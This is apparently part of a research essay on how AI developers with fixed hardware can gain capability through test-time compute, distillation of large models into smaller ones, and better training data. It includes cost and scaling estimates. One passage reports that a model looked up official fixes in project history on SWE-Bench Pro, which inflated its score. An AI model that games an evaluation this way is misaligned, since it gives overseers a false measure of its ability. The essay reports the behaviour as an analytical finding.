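It is unclear how far developers could get with the base models they already have. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher "relatively efficiently". They think that system could then probably build even more capable ones despite a cap on pretraining perplexity. They still support a cap because it would slow progress for a while, but they would also limit research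 into pretraining methods. Otherwise companies would build up a stock of unused methods, and progress could jump as soon as a company broke the cap or the cap was lifted.

They are judging what is plausible, and they say it is unclear how much further post-training can go without better base models. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 support their view. The evidence against it is that reinforcement learning improves strong base models more than weak ones, and that developers have already made the cheapest increases in reinforcement learning compute. Their view also depends on what "relatively efficiently" means. If the remaining improvement took a hundred times as much reinforcement learning compute as today's models, a developer that could keep buying chips might get there without a better base model, but one with a fixed stock probably could not.

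## More computation at the time of answering

A developer with no new chips can also get better answers from a model it has already trained by letting the model compute for longer on each question. This needs no training run, but every answer needs the extra computation, which on fixed hardware has to be taken from other answers or from research.

### Where the extra tokens go

The simplest method is a longer chain of reasoning. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, so it can work out an intermediate result, use it later, and go back if something looks wrong. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a crude way to control the length, called budget forcing. If the model is about to stop reasoning too early, the software blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and adds the word "Wait". If the model runs past its limit, the software inserts the marker and the model has to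 answer.

Commercial models have effort settings, typically from "low" to "max". Developers usually build these in during training, for example by penalizing attempts that exceed a token budget, as Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the weakness of a single chain of reasoning. If the model misunderstands the problem at the start, the error can only be caught within that chain, because there is no other attempt to compare it with.

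Repeated sampling avoids that weakness. The model answers the same question many times, and the software then picks one answer. It can use a program to check the answers, use another model to score them, or choose the most common answer by vote. Voting can work even when most attempts are wrong. A correct answer that appears in 30 percent of attempts wins if the wrong attempts are scattered over many different answers, but it loses if 45 percent of attempts make the same mistake. In that case, more attempts only make the wrong result more certain. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) drew 10,000 samples per problem on two mathematics benchmarks and found many problems where correct answers appeared so rarely that a vote would usually miss them.

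In a search, the software scores unfinished solutions, extends the promising ones and drops the rest. This uses fewer tokens on dead ends, but scoring also takes computation, and one bad score can make the software drop the right path early.

Agents combine these methods over long periods. A coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. When its text grows too long, the software replaces the older part with a summary. Several agents can also try the same task in parallel. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared using a given number of tokens for one longer attempt with dividing them among parallel attempts, in work for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Parallel attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks like software projects, presumably because each new attempt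 has to redo work that a longer one could have built on.

### What pass@k leaves out

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. With enough chips, a weak model can therefore seem able to do almost anything.

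However, the user still has to find the correct answer among the 100. Someone who picks one at random is right 1 percent of the time, exactly as before. With a checker that accepts every correct answer but also a share f of the wrong ones,

share of accepted answers that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

If p and f are both 1 percent, this is about 50 percent. More computation cannot raise it, because the formula does not depend on the number of attempts, k. With the same checker, a model that is right half the time would reach 99 percent.

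Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested resampling on short programming problems. They let models try again until a solution passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, then checked that solution with a much more thorough set. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often, and in many cases a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the researchers also included a penalty for accepting a wrong solution, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the problems that need many attempts are the hard ones, where false passes are most likely. The models they tested are now old, but the limit applies to new ones too, because more attempts don't make a solution that passes the tests any more likely to be correct.

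A scoring model can do more harm than a weak test. Hariri and colleagues note that accuracy can fall as the number of candidates grows, because the software picks the answer with the highest score, which may be the one the scorer most overrates. Proof checkers don't have this problem because they accept only valid proofs. That is probably one reason mathematics has benefited so much from large amounts of test-time compute.

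The formula is also wrong when attempts at the same problem tend to fail together. Suppose a model solves half the problems on a test with one attempt at each. If it has a 50 percent chance on every problem, ten attempts at each will solve about 99.9 percent of them. If it always solves the same half and never the rest, ten attempts will still solve only 50 percent.

Good models can get nearly the same questions wrong on every attempt, so that repeated attempts help little. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, all built from questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8 percent correctly in one attempt. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered practically 100 percent correctly at least once in four attempts, but this figure (pass@4) was only 97.9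 percent. Using different models doesn't guarantee independent errors either. In one group of four closely related spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same one.

### How accuracy grows with tokens

A 100-fold increase in test-time compute raised the score of OpenAI's o1 on AIME from about 20 to 80 percent, or about nine percentage points per doubling. Ord finds roughly the same slope for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on another version of AIME and for several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles.

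*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports similar gains for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, tested mainly on AIME problems. The model scored 37.8 percent with 2,000 tokens of reasoning, 46.5 percent with 4,000 and 53.8 percent with 8,000. The first doubling added 8.7 points with 2,000 extra tokens, and the second added 7.3 points with 4,000 extra tokens.

Agents with far larger budgets show the same pattern. AISI found that each doubling of tokens adds about the same amount to the success rate on its cybersecurity tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per task raised performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25 percent. About 8 percent of the cybersecurity tasks needed at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million.

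The returns look better when measured by task length. AISI estimates that, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models have an 80 percent chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, the task length rises to about 14 hours, so 20 times the tokens allowed tasks about seven times as long. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones, so better training raises the value of test-time compute.

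*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy levels off as computation increases, sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. It also found that more computation could not help a model solve problems beyond its ability.

### One model at several effort settings

Comparing the same model at different effort settings removes differences in training. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs at six effort settings, with two versions of the software that connects the model to the games. In the standard version, the model keeps only the notes it writes from one request to the next. OpenAI's version also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations.

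| Effort | Standard software | OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Raising effort from low to max increased the standard score by 45 points and cut the cost by almost a third, probably because more thought per move meant fewer wasted moves. The choice of software mattered even more than effort, and it also made the runs cheaper. A developer that can't add chips gets better value from software that spares the model from redoing its own reasoning than from paying for more reasoning.

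Higher effort is not always worth the cost. Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight models from 2026 on four benchmarks and looked at the tasks each model solved at every setting, where extra effort could not improve the result. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, rose from $0.27 to $1.24. Switching reasoning off could also raise costs. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna needed 21.5 calls per task on one benchmark, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

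Models sometimes failed tasks at a higher effort setting that they solved at a lower one. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at extra-high effort that it failed at high effort, but failed eight that it solved at high effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so these differences could easily be chance.

They also found that part of the apparent gain on SWE-Bench Pro came from the model looking up the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol read the official fix in the project's history on 16 percent of tasks at low effort and 75 percent at extra-high effort. With the history removed and internet access restricted, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77 to 59 percent.

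One way to reduce the waste is to start every task at the lowest effort and repeat it at the highest only if a checker rejects the result. For every model and benchmark tested, this succeeded at least as often as always using the highest effort. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0 to 88.6 percent and cut the cost by 17 percent. The method needs a reliable checker, though. When the models chose the effort themselves from the task description, they did no better than if it had been assigned at random.

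### Where longer reasoning helps little

In *Humanity's First Exam*, which includes both text and images, extra reasoning helped Gemini 4 Carbon much more on mathematical and rule-following questions than on visual ones. Kelly and colleagues measured how often the model got all four versions of a question right in all four attempts at each. When they cut its reasoning effort from high to low, this score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 percent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 percent on visual ones.

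About 73 percent of wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. An AI model assigned these causes, so the figure is approximate, though a second model gave nearly the same share. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on a different visual benchmark and attributed 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to wrong guesses about things the image did not show, and 5 percent to faulty logic.

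If a model misreads an image, a longer chain of reasoning mostly works from the wrong facts. Better models make fewer of these errors. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strict score on visual questions rose from 73.9 to 90.2 percent, although the newer model used fewer reasoning tokens on average across the benchmark. So the remedy seems to be better training, which a developer with fixed hardware has to run on its research chips.

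On HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, every model AISI tested also stopped improving within its usual compute budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

### Ord's decomposition

Ord tried to estimate how much of the progress since 2024 came from longer answers and how much from better training. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed was the model it started from. If the newer model in fact started from a better base, reinforcement learning, with answer length held equal, would account for even less of the gain.

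He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it used, then read off what it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's. The difference between that score and the older model's is the gain from training, with answer length held equal. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
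|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longer answers used up to about 30 times as many tokens. Ord concludes that companies have to pay for most of the gain again each time the model is used. If he is right, a developer with fixed hardware could offer most of the improvement to only a small share of its users.

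One reply is that the two parts are not really separate. The older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, and reinforcement learning taught the newer one to do so. Ord agrees with this. Without the training, most of the 28 points on MATH would not have been available at any answer length, so the split is partly a choice about how to credit the gain. It is still useful for working out how much computation each answer takes.

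The other reply is that answers won't keep needing 30 times as much computation. The two threefold savings in tokens from o1 to GPT-5, described earlier, would cut that to a little over three times as much. The trend seems to have continued. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 204 reasoning tokens per question, against 382 for GPT-6 Astra, and made fewer errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens.

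This second reply seems right for any given level of performance, but it doesn't settle what happens at the frontier, where users tend to use the saving for harder tasks. Size alone also doesn't produce the saving in the model family that *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined, since larger models were hardly more token-efficient than smaller ones.

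### Longer answers or more users

If each answer takes ten times as many tokens, the same chips can serve about a tenth as many requests. They may serve even fewer, because a chip must hold data in memory for all the text in each request, so it can handle fewer long requests at once.

Suppose the developer with a million H100-class chips uses half of them for serving. Its model activates 100 billion parameters per token, and the chips reach 10 percent of their peak speed. They then generate

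500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.1 / (2 × 10¹¹) = 250 million tokens per second

or about 22 trillion a day. The developer can divide these in very different ways:

| Tokens per request | Requests per day |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (a short answer) | 22 billion |
| 10,000 (an answer with long reasoning) | 2.2 billion |
| 10 million (a demanding agent task) | 2.2 million |
| 1 billion (a very large software project) | 22,000 |

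The figures in the last two rows are probably too low, because much of an agent's total is earlier text that it rereads, which chips process more efficiently than new text. But the rows differ so much that this hardly affects the comparison. Shared equally among a billion people, 22 trillion tokens a day would be 22,000 each, enough for two answers with long reasoning but far too few for an agent task.

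A few users could still get very capable systems. One of AISI's cybersecurity exercises takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also cites a test by Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, making progress on work that would have taken an engineer weeks. A billion tokens is less than 0.005 percent of the hypothetical developer's daily supply, so the developer could run a hundred such projects every day without noticeably affecting its other users.

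The total computation depends on how many requests get extra tokens. If 0.1 percent of requests use 100 times as many tokens as the rest, the total rises by about 10 percent. If 1 percent do, it doubles, and the chips can serve only half as many requests. Ordinary effort settings also change token use. In Simon Willison's *GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 SVG reasoning-effort comparison*, GPT-6 Astra used 1,906 tokens to produce a drawing at low effort and 12,638 at max. If those single runs are typical, the same chips could serve about 15 percent as many requests at max as at low.

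Whether a developer should use its chips for longer answers or for a larger training run also depends on the number of requests. Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that a small model with extra test-time compute could beat a much larger one on problems the small model already sometimes solved. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) optimizes pretraining and repeated sampling together.

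Ord cites two older estimates that using 1,000 times as much compute for inference improves performance about as much as using 100 times as much for training. LLaMA 3-70B took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and uses 7 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 500-token answer. Training with 100 times the compute would add 6.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP once, while 1,000 times as much inference would add 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to every answer. The two totals are equal at about 9 billion answers, ignoring the extra compute needed to run a larger model. Below that number, longer answers use less compute than more training. The estimates are rough and predate reasoning models, but they suggest why a laboratory working on a few hundred research problems should use its compute for long answers, while a company with a mass-market chatbot should use it for training.

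Cheaper models ease the limit on computing power for all users. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Sol equal to the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15 percent of the cost per task. If computation fell as much as cost, the same chips could do between six and seven times as many tasks at that level.

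## Distillation of large models into smaller ones

A smaller model needs less computation per token, so a developer with a fixed number of chips wants to serve its users with the smallest model that is good enough. The usual way to make a small model good is distillation, training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the leading companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper versions for customers.

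### What the student learns from

The most direct method is to match the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a text, the teacher has a probability for every token that might come next. Ordinary pretraining uses only the token that actually came next, while this kind of distillation uses the whole distribution. Write p(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and q(v) for the student's. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, averaged over all positions:

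KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Suppose the teacher gives "big" 70 percent, "large" 25 percent and everything else 5 percent, while the student gives them 40, 40 and 20 percent. The divergence is then about 0.20, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student learns that "large" was also a reasonable choice, which it could not have learned from the single word in the text. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) uses the loss −Σ p(v) × ln q(v), which differs from the KL divergence only by an amount the student can't change. The method needs access to the teacher's probabilities, so a developer can use it with its own models and with open ones. In its simple form, both models must also split text into the same tokens.

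Fine-tuning on text generated by the teacher requires much less access to the teacher, since the finished text is enough. The teacher answers many questions, and the student trains on the answers as ordinary text, with the loss −ln q(v) for each token v that the teacher generated. Because the teacher drew those tokens from its own distribution p, the loss is the same on average as in the first method, but the student trains on only one of the teacher's possible tokens at each position. The developer can also discard wrong answers so that the student trains only on correct ones. To pass on reasoning, the text has to include the teacher's intermediate steps.

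Both methods train the student on text it did not write. When it generates its own text, it makes mistakes that were absent from the training text and that it has not learned to recover from. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the attempt and the teacher scores every token. The usual objective is the reverse KL divergence, KL(q ‖ p), which penalizes the student for writing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability. This requires a teacher that can return probabilities for the student's text throughout training.

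On-policy distillation resembles reinforcement learning, except that the student gets feedback on each token instead of one pass or fail per rollout. By the earlier rules of thumb, it adds about 2 FLOP per token per teacher parameter. Research on the method grew quickly in 2026, much of it about problems with the method. The papers cited in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cover answers that get longer during training, students too different from their teachers, and stopping rollouts early to save compute. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also lists versions for teachers whose probabilities are hidden and for teachers and students with different tokenizers.

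### R1's distilled models

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in January 2025. It fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 800,000 samples generated with R1. It also trained Qwen2.5-32B directly with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science problems, for more than 10,000 steps. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these single-attempt scores, in percent:

| Test | 32B, reinforcement learning | 32B, distilled | 7B, distilled |
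|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 55.5 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 92.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 49.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 37.6 |

The distilled 32B model beat the reinforcement learning model on every test and came fairly close to R1's own AIME score of 79.8. Even the distilled 7B model beat the much larger reinforcement learning model on both mathematics tests, though not on science or programming. The imbalance was greater in a distilled 1.5B model, which scored 28.9 percent on AIME, above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 16.0, but only 33.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, where Claude scored 65.0. Methods of solving mathematics problems seem to fit into a small model more easily than broad knowledge does.

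Distillation probably also took less compute. If the 800,000 samples averaged 9,000 tokens, about as many as R1 used per competition mathematics problem, they totalled 7.2 billion tokens. R1 activates 37 billion parameters per token, so generating the samples would have taken about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the student on them once would have taken about 1.4 × 10²¹. If the reinforcement learning used the same batch size and rollout length as R1-Zero's, it took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly six times as much as generating the samples and training on them combined. The distillation estimate excludes discarded samples, repeated passes over the data and, most importantly, R1's own training.

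The comparison provides little evidence of what reinforcement learning could add after distillation, because DeepSeek skipped that step, though it expected the extra training to help substantially. The comparison also used a fairly weak base model, and in early experiments DeepSeek had found that a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one improved almost not at all on AIME with reinforcement learning. Distillation avoids this problem because the teacher supplies the successful solutions.

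### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge and colleagues studied distillation during pretraining, where the alternative is to train the small model on the same kind of text without a teacher. They used models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted the student's loss L_S with this formula:

L_S = L_T + g(L_T, L̃_S) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

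Here L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's parameter count, and D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on. L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached without a teacher, g describes how well the student can imitate that teacher, and the other letters are fitted constants. The formula omits the teacher's size and training data because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

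The factor g also reflects what researchers call the capacity gap. A better teacher improves the student up to a point, but a student has trouble imitating a teacher that is too far ahead and ends up worse than it would with a weaker one. A developer's best model is therefore not always the best teacher for its smallest model.

Whether distillation saves compute depends on which costs the developer counts. In the simple approximation,

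total FLOP ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The three terms are training the student, running the teacher over the student's data, and training the teacher. Take a 7-billion-parameter student that trains on 2 trillion tokens, with a teacher the size of LLaMA 3-70B:

- Training the student takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.
- Running the teacher takes 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than three times as much.
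- Training the teacher takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Even if the teacher already exists, the first two terms add up to enough compute to train the student without a teacher on 8.7 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. The fair comparison is therefore between the distilled student and one trained without a teacher on 8.7 trillion tokens. Distillation is more likely to come out ahead if the developer stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for several students.

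Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation outperforms ordinary pretraining if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, and if the compute used to train the student stays below a threshold that rises with the student's size. Above that threshold, ordinary pretraining does at least as well. If the teacher would have to be trained for a single student, training the student directly is the better choice. Companies with a flagship model usually meet the first condition, since they would have trained the flagship anyway.

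These results measure pretraining loss on English web text, so they do not contradict DeepSeek's. On web text, the student can always learn from the real next token, and the teacher only makes that signal less noisy. R1's solutions contained worked reasoning that ordinary text seldom includes, and the alternative was for the student to learn it through reinforcement learning. The newer on-policy methods are also part of post-training, where a developer should compare distillation with more reinforcement learning, again counting the compute used to run the teacher.

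### Better models or only cheaper ones

Distillation usually produces a student somewhat worse than its teacher, so by itself it doesn't improve on the best models available. It can improve the best model of a developer that is behind, just as distilling from R1 improved the smaller Qwen models. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond the current frontier may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

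Students sometimes outperform their teachers. In some of the runs by Busbridge and colleagues, students reached a lower loss than their teachers, which the group's formula cannot predict because it only adds to the teacher's loss. Filtering can also help, because a student trained only on the teacher's correct answers imitates output that is better than the teacher's average. A student can also learn from several teachers. Nemotron-Cascade 2, an Nvidia model listed in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, combined reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation across multiple subjects.

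On fixed hardware, the indirect effect of distillation is probably larger than the direct one, because a smaller model frees serving chips for training or longer answers and reduces the compute needed for reinforcement learning rollouts. But the developer gets this gain only if users don't respond to cheaper answers by asking for many more.

Distillation can save less computation than the drop in total parameters suggests. R1's 32-billion-parameter student needs nearly as much arithmetic per token as R1, which activates only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so the student mostly saves memory. The 7-billion-parameter student needs about a fifth of R1's arithmetic per token but is weaker, scoring 55.5 percent on AIME with one attempt. Taking the most common of 64 answers raises its score to 83.3 percent, slightly above R1's score for one attempt, but uses about 12 times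 as much arithmetic as that attempt if both models' answers are equally long.

### Thinking for a long time, then learning the result

A model could also be its own teacher. It works on hard problems for a long time, perhaps with many attempts at each, and a checker keeps the correct results. The developer then trains a successor to reach those results with little or no written reasoning. The successor works at length on harder problems, and the cycle repeats. This is appealing on fixed hardware because the developer spends the compute for long reasoning once, during training, instead of on every user request.

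The million-chip developer from the previous section would have enough compute for the early rounds. Its serving chips generate about 250 million tokens per second, so making one million-token attempt at each of a million problems would take a little over an hour. If only one attempt in a hundred succeeded, collecting a million solutions would take about five days.

The gains compound only if the successor learns something that carries over to new problems, rather than memorizing answers, and if long thinking then helps it about as much as it helped the original model. If each round doubled the length of tasks the model could handle, ten rounds would multiply that length by about 1,000. If the first round doubled it and each later round brought only half as many doublings as the one before, the total gain would never exceed a factor of four. The developer also needs a steady supply of harder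 problems with reliable checks, and each round must not need much more compute than the last.

The R1 scores suggest why the second requirement is difficult. Voting over many answers added 28 points to the 7B student's AIME score but only 7 points to R1's. Part of this difference is a ceiling effect, because R1 had fewer problems left to solve. The developer would need harder problems to test whether the benefit really shrinks.

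DeepSeek's own pipeline went through the loop roughly once. After a stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek collected successful answers, fine-tuned on them along with other data, and applied reinforcement learning again. On hard LiveCodeBench problems, the first stage of reinforcement learning raised the score from 23.2 to 30.4 percent, fine-tuning raised it to 33.2, and the second stage of reinforcement learning raised it to 34.4. The gains shrank, but the second reinforcement learning stage was shorter and aimed partly at general helpfulness. R1 still wrote long chains of reasoning, so these results don't show whether a successor can do without them.

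DeepSeek also tried a more ambitious method modeled on AlphaZero, the game-playing program that improves by searching ahead and then learning from the results. DeepSeek split answers into parts, searched through possible continuations with the help of a model that estimated their value, and trained both the language model and the value model on what the search found. This did not produce repeated improvement, because text has far more possible continuations than chess, the search got stuck in poor solutions, and the value model was hard to train well enough to guide it.

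More recent evidence is indirect. GPT-6.2 Astra uses fewer reasoning tokens than GPT-6 Astra and makes fewer errors. The loop would explain this, but so would better pretraining or a penalty on long answers. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several self-distillation methods, including one intended to replace search. Individual passes through the loop are therefore plausible and probably already part of ordinary training, but there is no public evidence yet that the gains compound over many passes.

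### How fast a given performance gets cheaper

Prices have fallen much faster than any of these experiments would suggest. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. An o3 model from January 2025 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question.

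The rate at which costs fall varies by subject and slows over time. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold a year on games and puzzles. They fell 75-fold a year when a level of performance was new, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up.

GPT-6.2 Sol fits this pattern. It came out only about two months after the equally capable GPT-6 Astra and costs about 15 percent as much per task. A 13-fold annual decline would have cut costs by only about a third in that time. The chips can hardly have changed in two months, so software, model design and pricing must account for almost all of the difference. The comparison doesn't show how much came from distillation.

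Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to separate the causes, with prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Anyone can run an open model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of the hardware. They therefore treated the faster fall in prices once closed models were included as an effect of competition. They then divided the fall for open models by the improvement in hardware, which gets about 30 percent cheaper each year for the same performance, and attributed the rest to algorithms. Their estimates for the most cost-efficient models imply these yearly factors:

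| Cause | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Better algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| **Total** | **5.3** | **11.7** |

"Algorithms" here includes distillation, better data and mixture-of-experts designs, so distillation accounts for an unknown part of a factor of about three. Gundlach and colleagues offer only one hint about the size of distillation's share. Prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest, and they think heavier use of distillation or mixture-of-experts designs in the better models might be one reason for the difference.

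The estimates are uncertain. The 90 percent interval for the algorithmic factor on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8, and the factor disappears when the analysis includes all open models rather than only the most cost-efficient ones. Nils H. Lehr, an Epoch AI reader, also objected that AI companies lose money, so they may be selling below cost, with investors paying for part of the price decline.

Without new chips, gains from better hardware would stop, and cutting profit margins would lower prices without producing any more answers. If better algorithms continued to triple efficiency each year, the same chips could do nine times as much work at a given level of performance after two years. If Epoch AI's 13-fold annual rate continued, they could do 169 times as much. The cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, so developers have spent much more than the savings on larger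 models and longer reasoning.

### Disputes over unauthorized distillation

Fine-tuning on a teacher's text requires only the text, so a company can distill a rival's model without the rival's consent. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs of this. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an experiment in which the company applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that was released before o1 and so could not have learned from o1's outputs. The resulting model scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, while the ordinary fine-tuned version scored 7.9 percent. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce reasoning without a teacher like o1, but it does not show what R1's training data contained.

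The accusations became more specific in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in violation of its terms. In June, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, puts that campaign at 151 million exchanges.

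On 8 September, the National Security Agency and other US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of model distillation (EconoTimes, *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*). Later that month, China warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*). OpenAI then accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

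In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. He calls Anthropic's accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors and points out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate in itself, but objects to companies using it to take a competitor's capabilities without permission. It also warns that the resulting models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

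Anthropic's figures count exchanges, and EconoTimes notes that they do not measure how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. The total of 16 million exchanges is large enough to matter, since it is 20 times the 800,000 samples DeepSeek needed to make a 32-billion-parameter model much better at reasoning. But not every exchange yields a useful training example, and a company that already has a strong model gains less from each one. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the disputed data, which only the accused companies could do.

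## Better training data without more chips

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, whether or not the model learns anything useful from that token. If a developer finds text from which the model learns more per token, the model reaches the same score with fewer tokens and proportionally fewer FLOP.

The cleanest way to measure this is to keep the model and the number of tokens constant and change only the data. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens from different sources and averaged its scores on 12 benchmarks:

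| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb, pages rated low for educational quality | 8.8 |
| FineWeb, pages rated high | 11.8 |
| DCLM | 13.8 |
| Half highly rated FineWeb, half web pages rewritten as tables with a question | 17.2 |

The FineWeb and DCLM datasets come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. DCLM came out of a 2024 benchmark that kept the model and training code the same so that researchers could compete on data alone.

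### Choosing the text

DCLM's filters keep English pages that contain ordinary words such as "the" and "with" and do not repeat themselves too much. They then remove near-duplicates and keep the pages that a small classifier rates highly. These steps left only 2.1 percent of the text in a sample that Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) examined in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*.

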